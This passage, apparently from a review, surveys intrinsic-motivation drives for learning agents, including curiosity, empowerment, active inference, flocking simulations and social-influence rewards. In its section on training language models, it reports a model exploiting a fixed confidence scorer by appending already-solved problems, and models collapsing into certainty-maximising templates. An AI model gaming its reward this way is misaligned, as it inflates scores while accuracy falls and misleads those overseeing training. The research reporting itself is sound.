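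Information gain approaches the same idea through the agent's beliefs. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, with parameters $\theta$, and its reward is how far a new observation $o$ shifts that distribution from where the earlier data $D$ had left it:

$$r^{i} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid D, o)\,\Vert\, p(\theta \mid D)\big)$$

Suppose the agent thinks the screen is equally likely to show pictures in an order the agent knows or at random. The first picture out of order rules out the known order and gives the agent exactly 1 bit of information. After that, the agent learns nothing more from the screen, although every picture still surprises it by 3.32 bits.

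This works only if the agent measures what it learns about how the world works. Belikov points out that an agent could instead measure what it learns about the present state of the world. Each throw of a fair die then gives the agent 2.58 bits, because looking at the die shows which of six faces is up. The television gives it 3.32 bits per picture, so the agent gets stuck watching it again.

Keeping a distribution over all possible models takes a lot of computation, so Hou and colleagues use a substitute that takes less. One network predicts the next observation. A second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that predicted error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that this reward is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero only when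 the information gain is zero.

In MountainCar, their agent visited 76.5% of the regions without the noisy action and 67.0% with it, the smallest drop among the seven methods they compared. Without the noisy action, however, four of the other six methods visited more regions, so resistance to noise involved a tradeoff. With the noisy action, an agent that used several models and sought places where they disagreed still visited 61.0% of the regions. Each method had only five runs, and the results varied enough that the gap between 61% and 67% may be chance.

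### Novelty

A drive for novelty rewards the agent for going where it has seldom been, whether or not it could predict what it found there. A common version gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, so the first visit is worth 1 and the hundredth 0.1. Over time the agent spreads its visits more evenly, which raises $H(S)$, the entropy of the states it visits. The agent has to visit states to raise $H(S)$, whereas its empowerment depends only on which states it could reach.

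The ten-picture television soon loses most of its reward. After 1,000 steps the agent has seen each picture about a hundred times, and another viewing earns about 0.1. Real static is a worse problem because even a black-and-white screen of 64 by 64 pixels can show $2^{4096}$ different pictures, so practically every frame is new and earns the full reward.

Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so counting how often each has appeared is of little use. Random network distillation, a method from 2018, replaces the count with a pair of networks that receive the same image. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which is large for images unlike any that network has trained on and small for familiar ones. The method doesn't predict the next image, so familiar images in a random order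 earn little reward.

*Montezuma's Revenge* has long been a hard test for these methods because the player scores so rarely. Hou and colleagues report that random network distillation needed 50 million steps to make real headway in the game, while their own learning-progress method needed 20 million. A third method, which they had to rebuild from its published description, scored nothing in 50 million steps. The comparison may favor their own method, but the results show how much experience even successful curiosity methods need.

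Belikov describes a less obvious failure that can occur when designers rescale novelty within each batch of runs. Because the most unusual run in a batch then always scores well, the agent can keep earning reward while its runs become more and more alike.

### Avoiding surprise

Other drives reward low surprise. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep what they sense close to what their own model predicts. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log_2 P(o)$, where $P$ is the probability under that model. Exact surprise is often hard to compute, so the theory uses an upper bound called variational free energy.

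An agent that minimised only surprise could find the most predictable place available and stay there, which critics call the dark-room problem. Active inference has two answers. One is that $P$ describes the conditions in which the creature normally lives, so an empty stomach is surprising and a dark room without food is a bad place to stay. The other is that agents also value information. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, sets out the quantity that such an agent minimises when it chooses a plan $\pi$. For each step, this expected free energy is approximately

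$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\Vert\, Q(s \mid \pi)\big)\Big]$$

where $Q$ is the agent's belief about the state of the world. The first term is the surprise that the agent expects, and the second is the information it expects to gain about the state.

Suppose this agent can look either at the random television or at a photograph of one of the ten pictures. If $P$ gives all ten pictures the same probability, each choice has an expected surprise of 3.32 bits. The agent would gain 3.32 bits of information by finding out which picture is on the television, but none from the photograph, because it already knows what the photograph shows. $G$ is therefore 0 for the television and 3.32 for the photograph, so the agent watches the television. Now suppose $P$ gives 90% to the picture in the photograph and divides the rest equally among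 the other nine. $G$ becomes 0.15 for the photograph and 2.54 for the television, so the agent looks at the photograph.

The formula can thus make an agent seek surprise or avoid it, depending on $P$. Kiefer notes that in computer models $P$ works much like a hand-written reward. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, treat $P$ as a way to encode extrinsic value and mostly leave it out. They also show that the rest of the active-inference framework can work with other drives, including empowerment. A surprise-minimising agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the expectations its designer gave it.

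### Variety under a constraint

Kiefer argues that active inference and empowerment share one principle of maximising entropy under a constraint. An empowered agent has many possible outcomes, but its actions must control them. An active-inference agent keeps its beliefs and plans as open as it can, but its observations must fit its model.

Kiefer's third case is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to take as many different paths through the world as possible. It maximises

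$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the earlier one. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are.

This formula shows how similar drives can reward opposite things. Suppose the agent randomly presses the ten buttons on the television's remote control, which gives its actions an entropy of 3.32 bits. If the remote works, each button brings up its own picture, so the results add no unpredictability. If it is broken, the pictures change at random and add another 3.32 bits. With both weights set to 1, the agent earns 6.64 bits per press from the broken remote and 3.32 from the working one. If $\beta$ is −1 instead, it earns nothing from the broken remote and still earns 3.32 from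 the working one.

Empowerment is also 0 bits for the broken remote and 3.32 bits for the working one, because it subtracts the unpredictability of results, $H(S' \mid s, a)$, from their variety. Belikov notes that a drive for prediction error rewards the same unpredictability that empowerment subtracts.

The maximum occupancy principle seems to have no constraint. Its agents stay alive in simulations anyway, because the simulations treat death as a state in which nothing varies any more. Kiefer objects that real death is a breakdown into disorder, which has more entropy than life and so should attract such an agent. On this view, the agent survives only because its designer has already separated it from the world and given it actions to keep. Kiefer's argument is conceptual and includes no new experiments. It is useful for comparing drives, but "maximise entropy under a constraint" predicts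 very little until somebody specifies the constraint.

### Skill discovery

Skill-discovery methods reward an agent for learning behaviours that an observer could tell apart. The best known is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each run the agent draws a number $z$, and its policy depends on $z$ throughout the run. The policy for one value of $z$ is a skill. A second network $q$ looks at the states the agent visits and guesses $z$, and the reward is

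$$r^{i} = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

With ten equally likely skills, the agent receives a reward of 3.32 bits when $q$ assigns probability 1 to the right skill and zero when $q$ assigns all ten the same probability. Another term rewards random actions within each skill, so that an observer has to recognise a skill by where it leads. Like empowerment, DIAYN measures information passing from the agent to the world, but its input is a skill that lasts for a whole run instead of a sequence of separate actions. It also draws skills from a fixed distribution, whereas empowerment uses the distribution that maximises this information.

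An agent can make its skills easy to recognise without making them useful. Belikov imagines an agent that starts at the centre of a disc and can see its exact position. It can assign each skill a wedge of the disc and take one small step into that wedge. Adding skills only makes the wedges thinner. A robot could also learn to wave its arms in a different pattern for each skill. Belikov suggests adding a reward for novelty, which would push the agent on the disc outwards. Even then, the objective doesn't specify how to combine the skills to reach a goal.

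The table shows the most reward per picture that each drive can give an agent that has learned how the ten-picture television works. On the random screen, the agent's actions have no effect. With the remote, each of ten buttons always brings up its own picture.

| Drive | What it rewards | Random screen | Working remote | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Wrong predictions | 3.32 bits | 0 | Watches noise |
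| Learning progress | Improvement in prediction | 0 | 0 | Hard to measure reliably |
| Information gain about the model | Change in beliefs about how the world works | 0 | 0 | Costly to compute |
| State-visitation entropy | An even spread of visits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | Counts meaningless differences |
| Surprise minimisation | Expected observations | −3.32 bits | 0 | Stays where nothing happens |
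| DIAYN | Skills that lead to distinguishable states | 0 | 3.32 bits | Learns trivial differences |
| Empowerment | Control over varied outcomes | 0 | 3.32 bits | Plays with switches |

### Training language models

Researchers now train language models using both drives toward surprise and drives away from it. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. To improve a model's reasoning, developers often have it attempt math or programming problems and reward it when an automatic check finds the answer correct. The model learns little from this extrinsic reward if it keeps trying the same failed approach.

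Curiosity bonuses encourage a language model to try different answers. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for answers to which the model assigns a low probability. Because a plain bonus could make training unstable, the method caps it at a fixed fraction of the task reward. Where a wrong answer scores 0, the cap is also 0, so a strange wrong answer earns nothing. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a count-based bonus, which it has to filter and scale down because a bonus on nearly every token encourages aimless exploration. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means.

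Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did the reverse and rewarded confidence. They called their method Intuitor, and its only reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's distribution over the next token is from uniform:

$$u(q, o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is an answer of $|o|$ tokens, $o_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0 bits, a 90/10 split scores 0.74 bits, and a 99/1 split scores 2.33 bits. The model wrote seven answers to each problem. Training made the answers with above-average self-certainty more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

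Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing it any correct answers. They compared it with a copy that earned its reward for correct answers:

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
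| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

The confident model was slightly worse at mathematics and clearly better at programming, even though its training with this method did not include programming. Some of the method's gains may have little to do with reasoning. A smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so it must have already had much of the ability it needed.

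Confidence is useful as a reward only while confident answers tend to be correct. When Zhao and colleagues had a fixed copy of the original model score the answers, the model in training learned to exploit the scoring after about 100 updates. It added a second, already solved problem to the end of each answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training scored its own answers, and they concluded that using a scorer that changed during training prevented such exploitation.

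Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. *Two is better than one* (2026) also took the scores from the model in training. When self-certainty was the only reward, the model collapsed into templates of about 100 tokens that hardly varied with the question. A text the model can recite with near certainty scores well whatever the question, so the template is the equivalent of a dark room. The experiments differed in several ways, and Zhao and colleagues may have trained under conditions in which the problem didn't appear. *Know When to Explore* (2025) also reports that models exploited a certainty reward, and limits the damage by rescaling certainty to between 0 and 1 within each group of answers.

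Some methods therefore combine rewards. *Two is better than one* adds a reward for agreement among the model's final answers to the same question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) pairs a reward for consistent reasoning with a curiosity bonus, because a model's answers can grow more alike during training and leave little to compare.

### No term for welfare

Biehl and colleagues define an intrinsic motivation as a function of the actions an agent is considering and its predictions about their consequences. Like Oudeyer and Kaplan's condition, this definition includes no term for anyone's welfare.

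Suppose a man reacts in one of ten equally likely ways whenever a robot hides his keys. Each reaction gives a robot that seeks prediction error 3.32 bits, the same as a picture on the random television. A robot that seeks learning progress will lose interest in him once it has learned that his reactions are random. If he instead reacts to each of ten provocations in a different, reliable way, he gives a robot that seeks empowerment 3.32 bits, the same as the working remote. None of these calculations includes how much he minds. A designer could include his contentment among the expected observations of an active-inference agent, but would first have to specify which observations count as contentment.

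## What groups of agents do when each seeks its own empowerment

If a drive for empowerment were enough to make agents behave well, agents with that drive should behave well when they share a world. Researchers have simulated such groups without rewarding the agents for helping or even approaching each other. In some simulations the agents gather and move as a group, while in others they avoid each other or split into opposing streams.

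Agents in a simulated crowd can coordinate and be sociable without having any concern for one another. Agents coordinate when their actions fit together, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. They are sociable when they seek company or stay in it. They have concern for another agent only when they act for that agent's good and not just their own. A pickpocket, for example, times his movements to his victim's and prefers a crowd to an empty street, so he is coordinated and sociable, but he has no concern for the people around him.

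### Another agent as help or as noise

Suppose a staircase light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and flipping either changes the light. If you are alone, you have 1 bit of control over the light. If a housemate downstairs flips her switch at random half the time, you have none, because the light is equally likely to end up on or off whatever you do. If she flips it one time in ten, you have 0.53 bits. If you know in advance what she will do, you have 1 bit again, however often she flips it.

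Suppose your tall housemate can hand you any of eight books from a shelf you can't reach. She adds 3 bits to your empowerment if she reliably fetches the one you point to, but nothing if she ignores your pointing and picks a book at random.

An agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay near agents that respond to it reliably and to keep away from those it can't predict. Whether it stays near its neighbours or keeps away depends on what it can sense and how well it can predict them.

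### Company on a grid

In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked when two agents gain empowerment from each other. They put two agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each agent moved one cell at a time and could not enter cells occupied by the other's body. The researchers varied the size of the bodies, which changed how often the agents got in each other's way, and how many of the six bits describing the other's position each agent could sense, from none to all. The sensors were noisy, and the researchers measured one-step empowerment averaged over all starting positions.

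The agents gained empowerment only if they could collide and could sense something about each other's positions. Once they could collide, more shared information always helped. Larger bodies helped up to a point, but Capdepuy and colleagues report that empowerment fell when the agents blocked each other most of the time.

They conclude that empowerment could be a natural drive towards collective behaviour. However, the effect was tiny, with every value below 0.02 bits, and it depends on the averaged measure. An agent that doesn't know where it started can't tell from its present position which way it just moved. Sensing the other agent immediately to its right gives it a clue that it may have tried to move right and been blocked. An agent that knew its starting position could usually tell its moves apart without a collision.

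In a second experiment, many agents moved at random, and each sensed only how crowded its surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because agents could hardly move when the grid was nearly full and had little to affect when it was nearly empty. But the benefit of having other agents nearby is partly due to the choice of sensor. An agent alone on the grid would sense zero neighbours whatever it did, so its empowerment would be zero.

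In the third experiment, 1,000 agents acted on the drive in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each sensed the number of agents in the seven-by-seven square around it. After every million moves, the program used the accumulated record to recalculate the empowerment associated with each sensor reading, and the agents then moved towards the readings with the highest empowerment. They formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them, and structures that pulsed between high and low density. All the stable structures that Capdepuy and colleagues saw eventually broke up, because a new pattern of movement replaced the one that had produced them. The agents coordinated, and those in clusters stayed close together, but they were seeking particular readings on a sensor that counted neighbours.

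In 2012, the same team, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, asked in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* how much two agents can gain by coordinating. They treated the world as a channel with two senders whose actions together determine one result. Suppose two people each press a left or a right button. A lamp turns red if both press left, green if both press right, and a random one of the two colours if they disagree. The lamp can carry at most 0.5 bits of information about what they pressed if they choose independently, but 1 bit if they follow a shared signal and always agree.

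Doubling seems to be the largest possible gain, since Capdepuy and colleagues found nothing larger in a numerical search of about 1.5 million such channels. They also proved that the gain disappears if one leaves out the information the senders already share. In the lamp example, two people who always follow the signal pass on only the signal's content. The gain gives a pair of agents a reason to coordinate if they value their combined influence, but an agent that maximises only its own influence may have no such reason.

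### Keeping away from unpredictable agents

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) tested the effect of noise using two discs that moved on a flat surface and bounced off each other when they touched. The first disc could steer within 45 degrees at each step and sensed its own position and velocity. To estimate its four-step empowerment, the program tried 625 steering sequences ten times each from every starting point. The second disc either turned at random, moved in a predictable straight line, or stayed still.

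The first disc lost much more empowerment on a possible collision course with the random disc than on one with either of the other discs. When it chose each move to maximise its empowerment, it mostly steered around the random disc, and only three of the plotted paths ended in a collision. It did not steer around the predictable disc, and most of the paths plotted for that case ended in collisions.

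Discs that started overlapping sprang apart, and the extra speed let the first disc reach more places. Its empowerment was therefore high in some overlapping positions, especially when it could predict the rebound. The first disc avoided the random disc because the random disc made the first disc's future uncertain. The calculation did not include any harm a collision would do to the other disc.

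Salge and colleagues suggest that empowerment could lead a robot following a person to keep a safe distance, since people are hard to predict. They add that a robot that learned to predict someone could work closer to them, and over a long horizon it might even approach an unfamiliar person to learn how they behave. Better prediction could make the robot more sociable without making it more considerate. To make the robot avoid all collisions, they suggest changing its model of the world so that it expects to break down on impact.

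### Flocks that keep their views open

The clearest case of agents staying together comes from future-state maximisation, a drive closely related to empowerment. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated agents with this drive, which chose each move to maximise the number of different views they could have in the near future. Each agent was a disc on an endless plane, with a ring of 40 sensors that each registered whether other agents filled most of its section of the view. At each step the agent could continue at normal speed, speed up, slow down, or turn 15 degrees left or right.

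The agent chose each move by looking four steps ahead. Each of its five possible moves led to a branch of up to 156 future positions, and the agent worked out what it would see from each position if all the other agents kept going straight. It then picked the move whose branch contained the largest number of different views. When the world is predictable, counting reachable states like this is close to measuring empowerment, which is the logarithm of such a count.

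Groups of 50 agents formed moving flocks. Their alignment was about 0.98, on a scale where 0 means their headings cancel out and 1 means they all share one heading. This is within 1% of a typical value for starlings. Such order is compatible with a drive for variety because the agents value variety in their future views, not in their present arrangement. Charlesworth and Turner explain that an agent close to its neighbours, and moving with them, can greatly change what it sees with a small shift in position, whereas an agent that has left the flock behind sees almost the same thing wherever it turns.

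The flocks held together only under certain conditions. With a horizon of fewer than four steps, agents drifted away from groups of 50 increasingly often. If the agents started too far apart, or pointing in too many directions, they could not foresee the dense flock within their horizon and broke up into smaller groups. The flocks also needed sensors that were neither so fine that every view was unique nor so coarse that most views looked the same.

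Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, obtained similar flocks by maximising the entropy of future views instead of counting them. Fast agents that turned moderately formed aligned flocks, while other settings gave disordered groups or rotating clusters. Turner then made the agents' predictions of each other less certain. In groups of 250, alignment was highest when an agent allowed for random turns of 5 to 7 degrees per step, about as much as its neighbours actually turned. Alignment broke down when agents expected random turns of about 45 degrees, but turns of about 12 degrees were enough to break it down when they affected the agents' actual movements.

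Empowerment subtracts variety that the agent doesn't control, but neither version of this drive does. If the neighbours move and change the view, the new view counts even if the agent didn't cause it. An agent that maximised true empowerment over the same views might be less attracted to unpredictable neighbours.

Charlesworth and Turner's agents also collided 100 to 1,000 times less often than a control comparison would predict, although no force pushed them apart. But the programme treated a collision as the end of that branch of the future, so moves that risked a collision also risked losing all the views that would have followed. The model had no such rule for staying close and aligned, which makes those results more impressive.

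The simulation shows that agents can stay together and align without a rule telling them to. A University of Warwick announcement went further, presenting the work as a clue to how social cooperation emerges in animals because it explains what individuals gain from working in groups. The simulation doesn't establish such a gain, since it had no food or predators and didn't measure whether an agent's presence made another better off. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, similarly argued from an abstract model that agents can often keep the most future paths open by staying together. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024) reports that four different intrinsic motivation algorithms all led artificial fish to group.

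### When each agent is the others' interference

In April 2026, Tristan Shah, Daniel Polani, Ilya Nemenman and Stas Tiomkin extended the empowerment measure to groups in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They used a telecommunications model called the interference channel, in which several people transmit at once and each transmission disturbs the others' reception. An agent's actions are treated as a signal sent to its own future state, with the other agents' actions adding noise.

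If each agent can push in only one direction, and all the effects are small enough to add up, the empowerment of agent $n$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_{nn}^2 P_n}{N_n + \sum_{m \neq n} g_{nm}^2 P_m}\right)$$

Here $P_n$ is the agent's effort, $N_n$ is the noise in its sensor, and $g_{nm}$ is how strongly a push by agent $m$ shifts what agent $n$ senses. Suppose an agent has an effort of 3, and $g_{nn}$ and $N_n$ are both 1. Alone, it has 1 bit of empowerment. If a second agent with the same effort can shift what the first agent senses just as strongly, the total noise rises from 1 to 4, and the first agent's empowerment falls to 0.40 bits.

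An agent that can push in several directions divides its effort among them by water-filling, and interference from other agents raises the floor of the imaginary tank. In the earlier example, with floor heights of 0.25 and 1 and a total effort of 0.5, the agent had 0.79 bits of empowerment without interference. If a neighbour's pushes raise the first floor to 1.25, the agent's best split is 0.125 on the first direction and 0.375 on the second, and its empowerment falls to 0.30 bits.

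That new split changes the noise its neighbour faces, so the neighbour must recalculate too. In this method, called iterative water-filling, the agents take turns responding to each other's latest choices until the choices stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. Under certain conditions, the process reaches the same equilibrium wherever it starts.

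These choices are pushes the agents could make, not the ones they actually make. To act, each agent picks the push that most increases its own empowerment in the next state, assuming that the others do nothing at that moment. Unlike the predictable disc in the 2013 experiment, a neighbour therefore counts as noise even if its behaviour is perfectly regular. It can still help, but only through its position, which may change how far the agent's pushes carry.

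### Two pendulums and a tendon

Shah and colleagues first applied the method to two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. An elastic tendon joined their tips, so each could pull on the other. Each agent sensed only its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. As with a single pendulum, empowerment gave each agent an incentive to swing upright.

The outcome depended on the strength of the motors. When one pendulum's motor was much stronger, that pendulum usually swung up and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were closer in strength, both pendulums could get upright together. With a maximum torque below about 0.5, in the simulation's units, neither agent got upright by seeking its own empowerment. A pendulum counted as upright if it was within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical, which is a generous criterion.

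Shah and colleagues call the case where both pendulums are upright "cooperation". In the terms used above it is coordination, since each agent was only trying to increase control over its own angle. Each pendulum also generally had less empowerment in this case than a single dominant one had in the strongly unequal cases. This suggests that neither held back out of goodwill, and that an agent with a stronger motor would have no reason to stop at an equal outcome. Two pendulums are a very simple case, but the same drive produced both an equal outcome and dominance when only the agents' strength changed.

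### A flock that splits in two

The second test used a flock of 125 agents, based on a standard physics model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues. The agents moved at a constant speed, and an alignment rule turned each one towards the headings of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each agent speed up or slow down its own turning. Each agent sensed only its own heading, so its empowerment measured how well it could choose which way to face.

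With the alignment rule alone, the flock soon moved in one direction. Its order parameter, the same 0-to-1 scale of alignment, approached 1.0, and average empowerment fell steadily. The rule would have pulled back any agent that turned away from its neighbours, so an agent's own pushes had little lasting effect. When the agents sought empowerment, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment stayed much higher.

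The flock was ordered, though. The agents started with random headings, then formed thin strands and later a band that wrapped around their world, whose opposite edges were connected. They ended up in two streams moving in opposite directions. Equal streams cancel out in the order parameter. If 63 agents go east and 62 go west, it is less than 0.01, even though every agent heads the same way as those beside it. No agent planned this pattern, and agents far apart hardly affected each other. The influence between the closest pairs was on average about 700 times as strong as between pairs in the next range of distances.

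### Why one flock stays together and the other divides

Both groups of agents keep their options open, but the options are different. An agent in Charlesworth and Turner's flock has a variety of possible future views only because there are other agents to see. Alone on the plane, it would have one blank view whatever it did, so its empowerment, the logarithm of the number of possible views, would be 0. An agent in the flock of 125 seeks control over its own heading. It would have that control if it were alone, and neighbours that agree on a direction reduce it.

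The agents in the two flocks also treated their neighbours differently. In Charlesworth and Turner's 2019 flock, each agent assumed that the others would fly straight on, so a neighbour added views without adding uncertainty. In Shah and colleagues' 2026 flock, agents counted everything their neighbours might do as noise. Charlesworth and Turner built no alignment rule into their model, and the drive produced alignment, whereas Shah and colleagues started with a rule that aligns the flock, and the drive worked against it.

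Shah and colleagues attribute the contrast largely to the choice of sensor. That is probably the main reason, but the two simulations differ in too many ways to prove it. A direct test would give the 125 agents a circular field of view and keep everything else the same. If they then stayed together, a designer could turn sociable behaviour on or off by choosing what the agents sense, without changing the drive.

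### Messages that mean nothing

Belikov describes how agents that can communicate could gain empowerment from conversation without developing a useful social life. Two agents take turns sending each other symbols from a shared alphabet. One sends a symbol at random, and the other replies predictably, for instance by repeating it. The reply reveals which symbol the sender chose, so the sender has influenced what it senses next. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, each agent can gain up to 6 bits of empowerment per exchange, and it gains the most by choosing its symbols entirely at random.

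An observer would see two coordinated, sociable agents that seek each other out, wait their turn and always answer. But their messages would not have to refer to anything or teach either agent anything useful, and a good echo would work as well as a partner. Belikov adds that if replying used energy, an agent might stop answering, which would lower the other's empowerment.

This argument is theoretical, but it poses a problem for anyone who would use communication as evidence of cooperation. Belikov also considers whether other agents might stop an agent from playing endlessly with one easily controlled object. Competition and unpredictable neighbours could disturb such play, but the agents could instead divide the territory so that each keeps an object to itself, or settle into habits so regular that nothing disturbs them.

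### Agents that maximise another's empowerment

An agent can also aim to increase another agent's empowerment. Belikov distinguishes between increasing another agent's control, increasing one's own influence over that agent, and increasing the joint control of a whole group. Agents that each pursue their own empowerment won't necessarily achieve any of these. Shah and colleagues tested the first by instructing some agents to maximise another's empowerment instead of their own, an approach they call altruistic.

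When the right-hand pendulum's agent pursued this objective and the left-hand one still sought its own empowerment, the left pendulum got upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it couldn't when both agents were selfish. A strong agent could now use the tendon to lift a weak one instead of holding it down. Giving the helper a stronger motor widened the range further.

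Shah and colleagues also tested a flock of 100, in which one agent, which they call the leader, sought its own empowerment and the other 99 sought to increase the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose. The 99 aligned with each other, and the leader moved in the opposite direction. The alignment rule may explain why this helps. When an agent faces directly against its neighbours, a slight turn to either side decides which way the rule will swing it round, just as a slight tilt decides which way an upright pendulum falls.

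These helpers come closer to showing concern than any other agents in these experiments, since they act for another agent's sake in the one respect that the objective measures. But they didn't develop this from a drive for their own empowerment, because the experimenters chose both the objective and the agent it would serve. The 99 helpers gave up their own freedom of direction so that one agent could turn more easily, and each helper's objective gave no weight to what the other 98 lost.

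## Drives that make agents respond to one another

Agents that maximise another agent's empowerment help it because a designer wrote that agent into their objective. Other drives include other agents in their formulas less explicitly. One rewards an agent for changing what others do, and another treats a partner's hunger as the agent's own. An automatic search can also set how much weight an agent gives to others' rewards. If agents with these drives help each other, the help may come from the drive, from something else the designer supplied, or from an environment where helping benefits the helper.

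### Cleanup and Harvest

Many of the experiments use two computer games, *Cleanup* and *Harvest*. In both, five agents move around a grid, see only the area near them, and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. In *Cleanup*, waste builds up in a river away from the apple field. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. An agent can clean the river, but this earns it nothing and keeps it away from the apples. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and don't grow back where agents have picked an area bare. Agents in both games can also fire a beam. The agent that fires it loses 1 point, and any agent it hits loses 50.

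Both games are social dilemmas. Each agent earns more if it leaves the cleaning or the restraint to others, but if all of them do so, they all earn less. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same conflict among people who played *Cleanup*. Participants who contributed more than the rest of their group collected fewer apples than the rest, but groups that contributed more collected more apples.

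### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for influencing what others do. An agent compares what another agent is likely to do next with what that agent would be likely to do, on average, across all the actions the first agent might have taken. The actions it might have taken but didn't are called counterfactual. For agent $k$, the influence reward is

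$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\Big\Vert\, \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\, p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\Big)$$

where $a^j$ is the action of another agent $j$, $s^j$ is what $j$ perceives, and $\tilde a^k$ runs over the actions open to $k$. The total reward is $\alpha e^k + \beta c^k$, where $e^k$ is the agent's score in the game and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

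Suppose an agent walks to the apple field half the time and otherwise stands still. Its partner goes to the field 90% of the time when the agent walks there and 10% of the time when it stands still, so the partner goes there half the time on average. Either action by the agent shifts the partner's chances from 50/50 to 90/10 or 10/90, which gives the agent a reward of 0.53 bits. If the partner ignored the agent, the reward would be zero.

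On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so it measures the agent's effective empowerment over its partner's next move. Like other measures of effective empowerment, it depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent walks to the field only one time in ten, each walk earns 1.79 bits because walking is rare, but standing still earns only 0.04 bits, so the average falls to 0.21 bits.

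Jaques and colleagues tested three versions. In the first, the program read the other agents' probabilities directly from their neural networks, and only some agents received the influence reward. In the second, agents could also send each other symbols, and the influence reward trained only their choice of symbol. In the third, each agent learned its own model of how the others behave, so it could compute the reward without access to their networks. The table gives the group's total score at the end of training.

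| What the agents' reward included | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 89 | 485 |
| Own score and a penalty for inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Own score and influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Own score and influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Own score and influence, using a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

The penalty for inequality comes from earlier work by Edward Hughes and colleagues, whose agents could see each other's rewards. Agents trained with any version of the influence reward did better than agents that sought only their own score, but no version did better than the inequality penalty in both games. Jaques and colleagues ran each version with five random seeds, using the settings that had worked best.

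High group scores don't always come from restraint. Some *Harvest* groups scored very well because one agent never learned to collect apples, which left more for the others to harvest sustainably. Jaques and colleagues discarded those runs. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a version of *Harvest* where the beam temporarily removes its target from the game. Agents learn to remove their rivals, and the apples last because fewer agents are picking them.

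### How the influencers signalled

In one high-scoring *Cleanup* run, only one agent, the influencer, had the influence reward. The other agents wandered about while they waited for apples, but the influencer moved only when it was going after one. An agent that couldn't see the apple could therefore learn of it by watching the influencer. When the influencer didn't move towards the field, an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. Nobody had programmed this code, which Jaques and colleagues compare to the waggle dance of bees.

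Under the best settings for this version of *Cleanup*, the agents being influenced also received the influence reward, so the result there may depend partly on a drive to respond to others.

When agents could send symbols, the best setting in *Cleanup* trained the choice of symbol only on influence, not on the sender's own score. Listeners ignored most messages, and influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that responded more to messages also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful to listeners. But the correlation could also arise if settings that help agents learn well raise both responsiveness and scores.

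### Helping and manipulating

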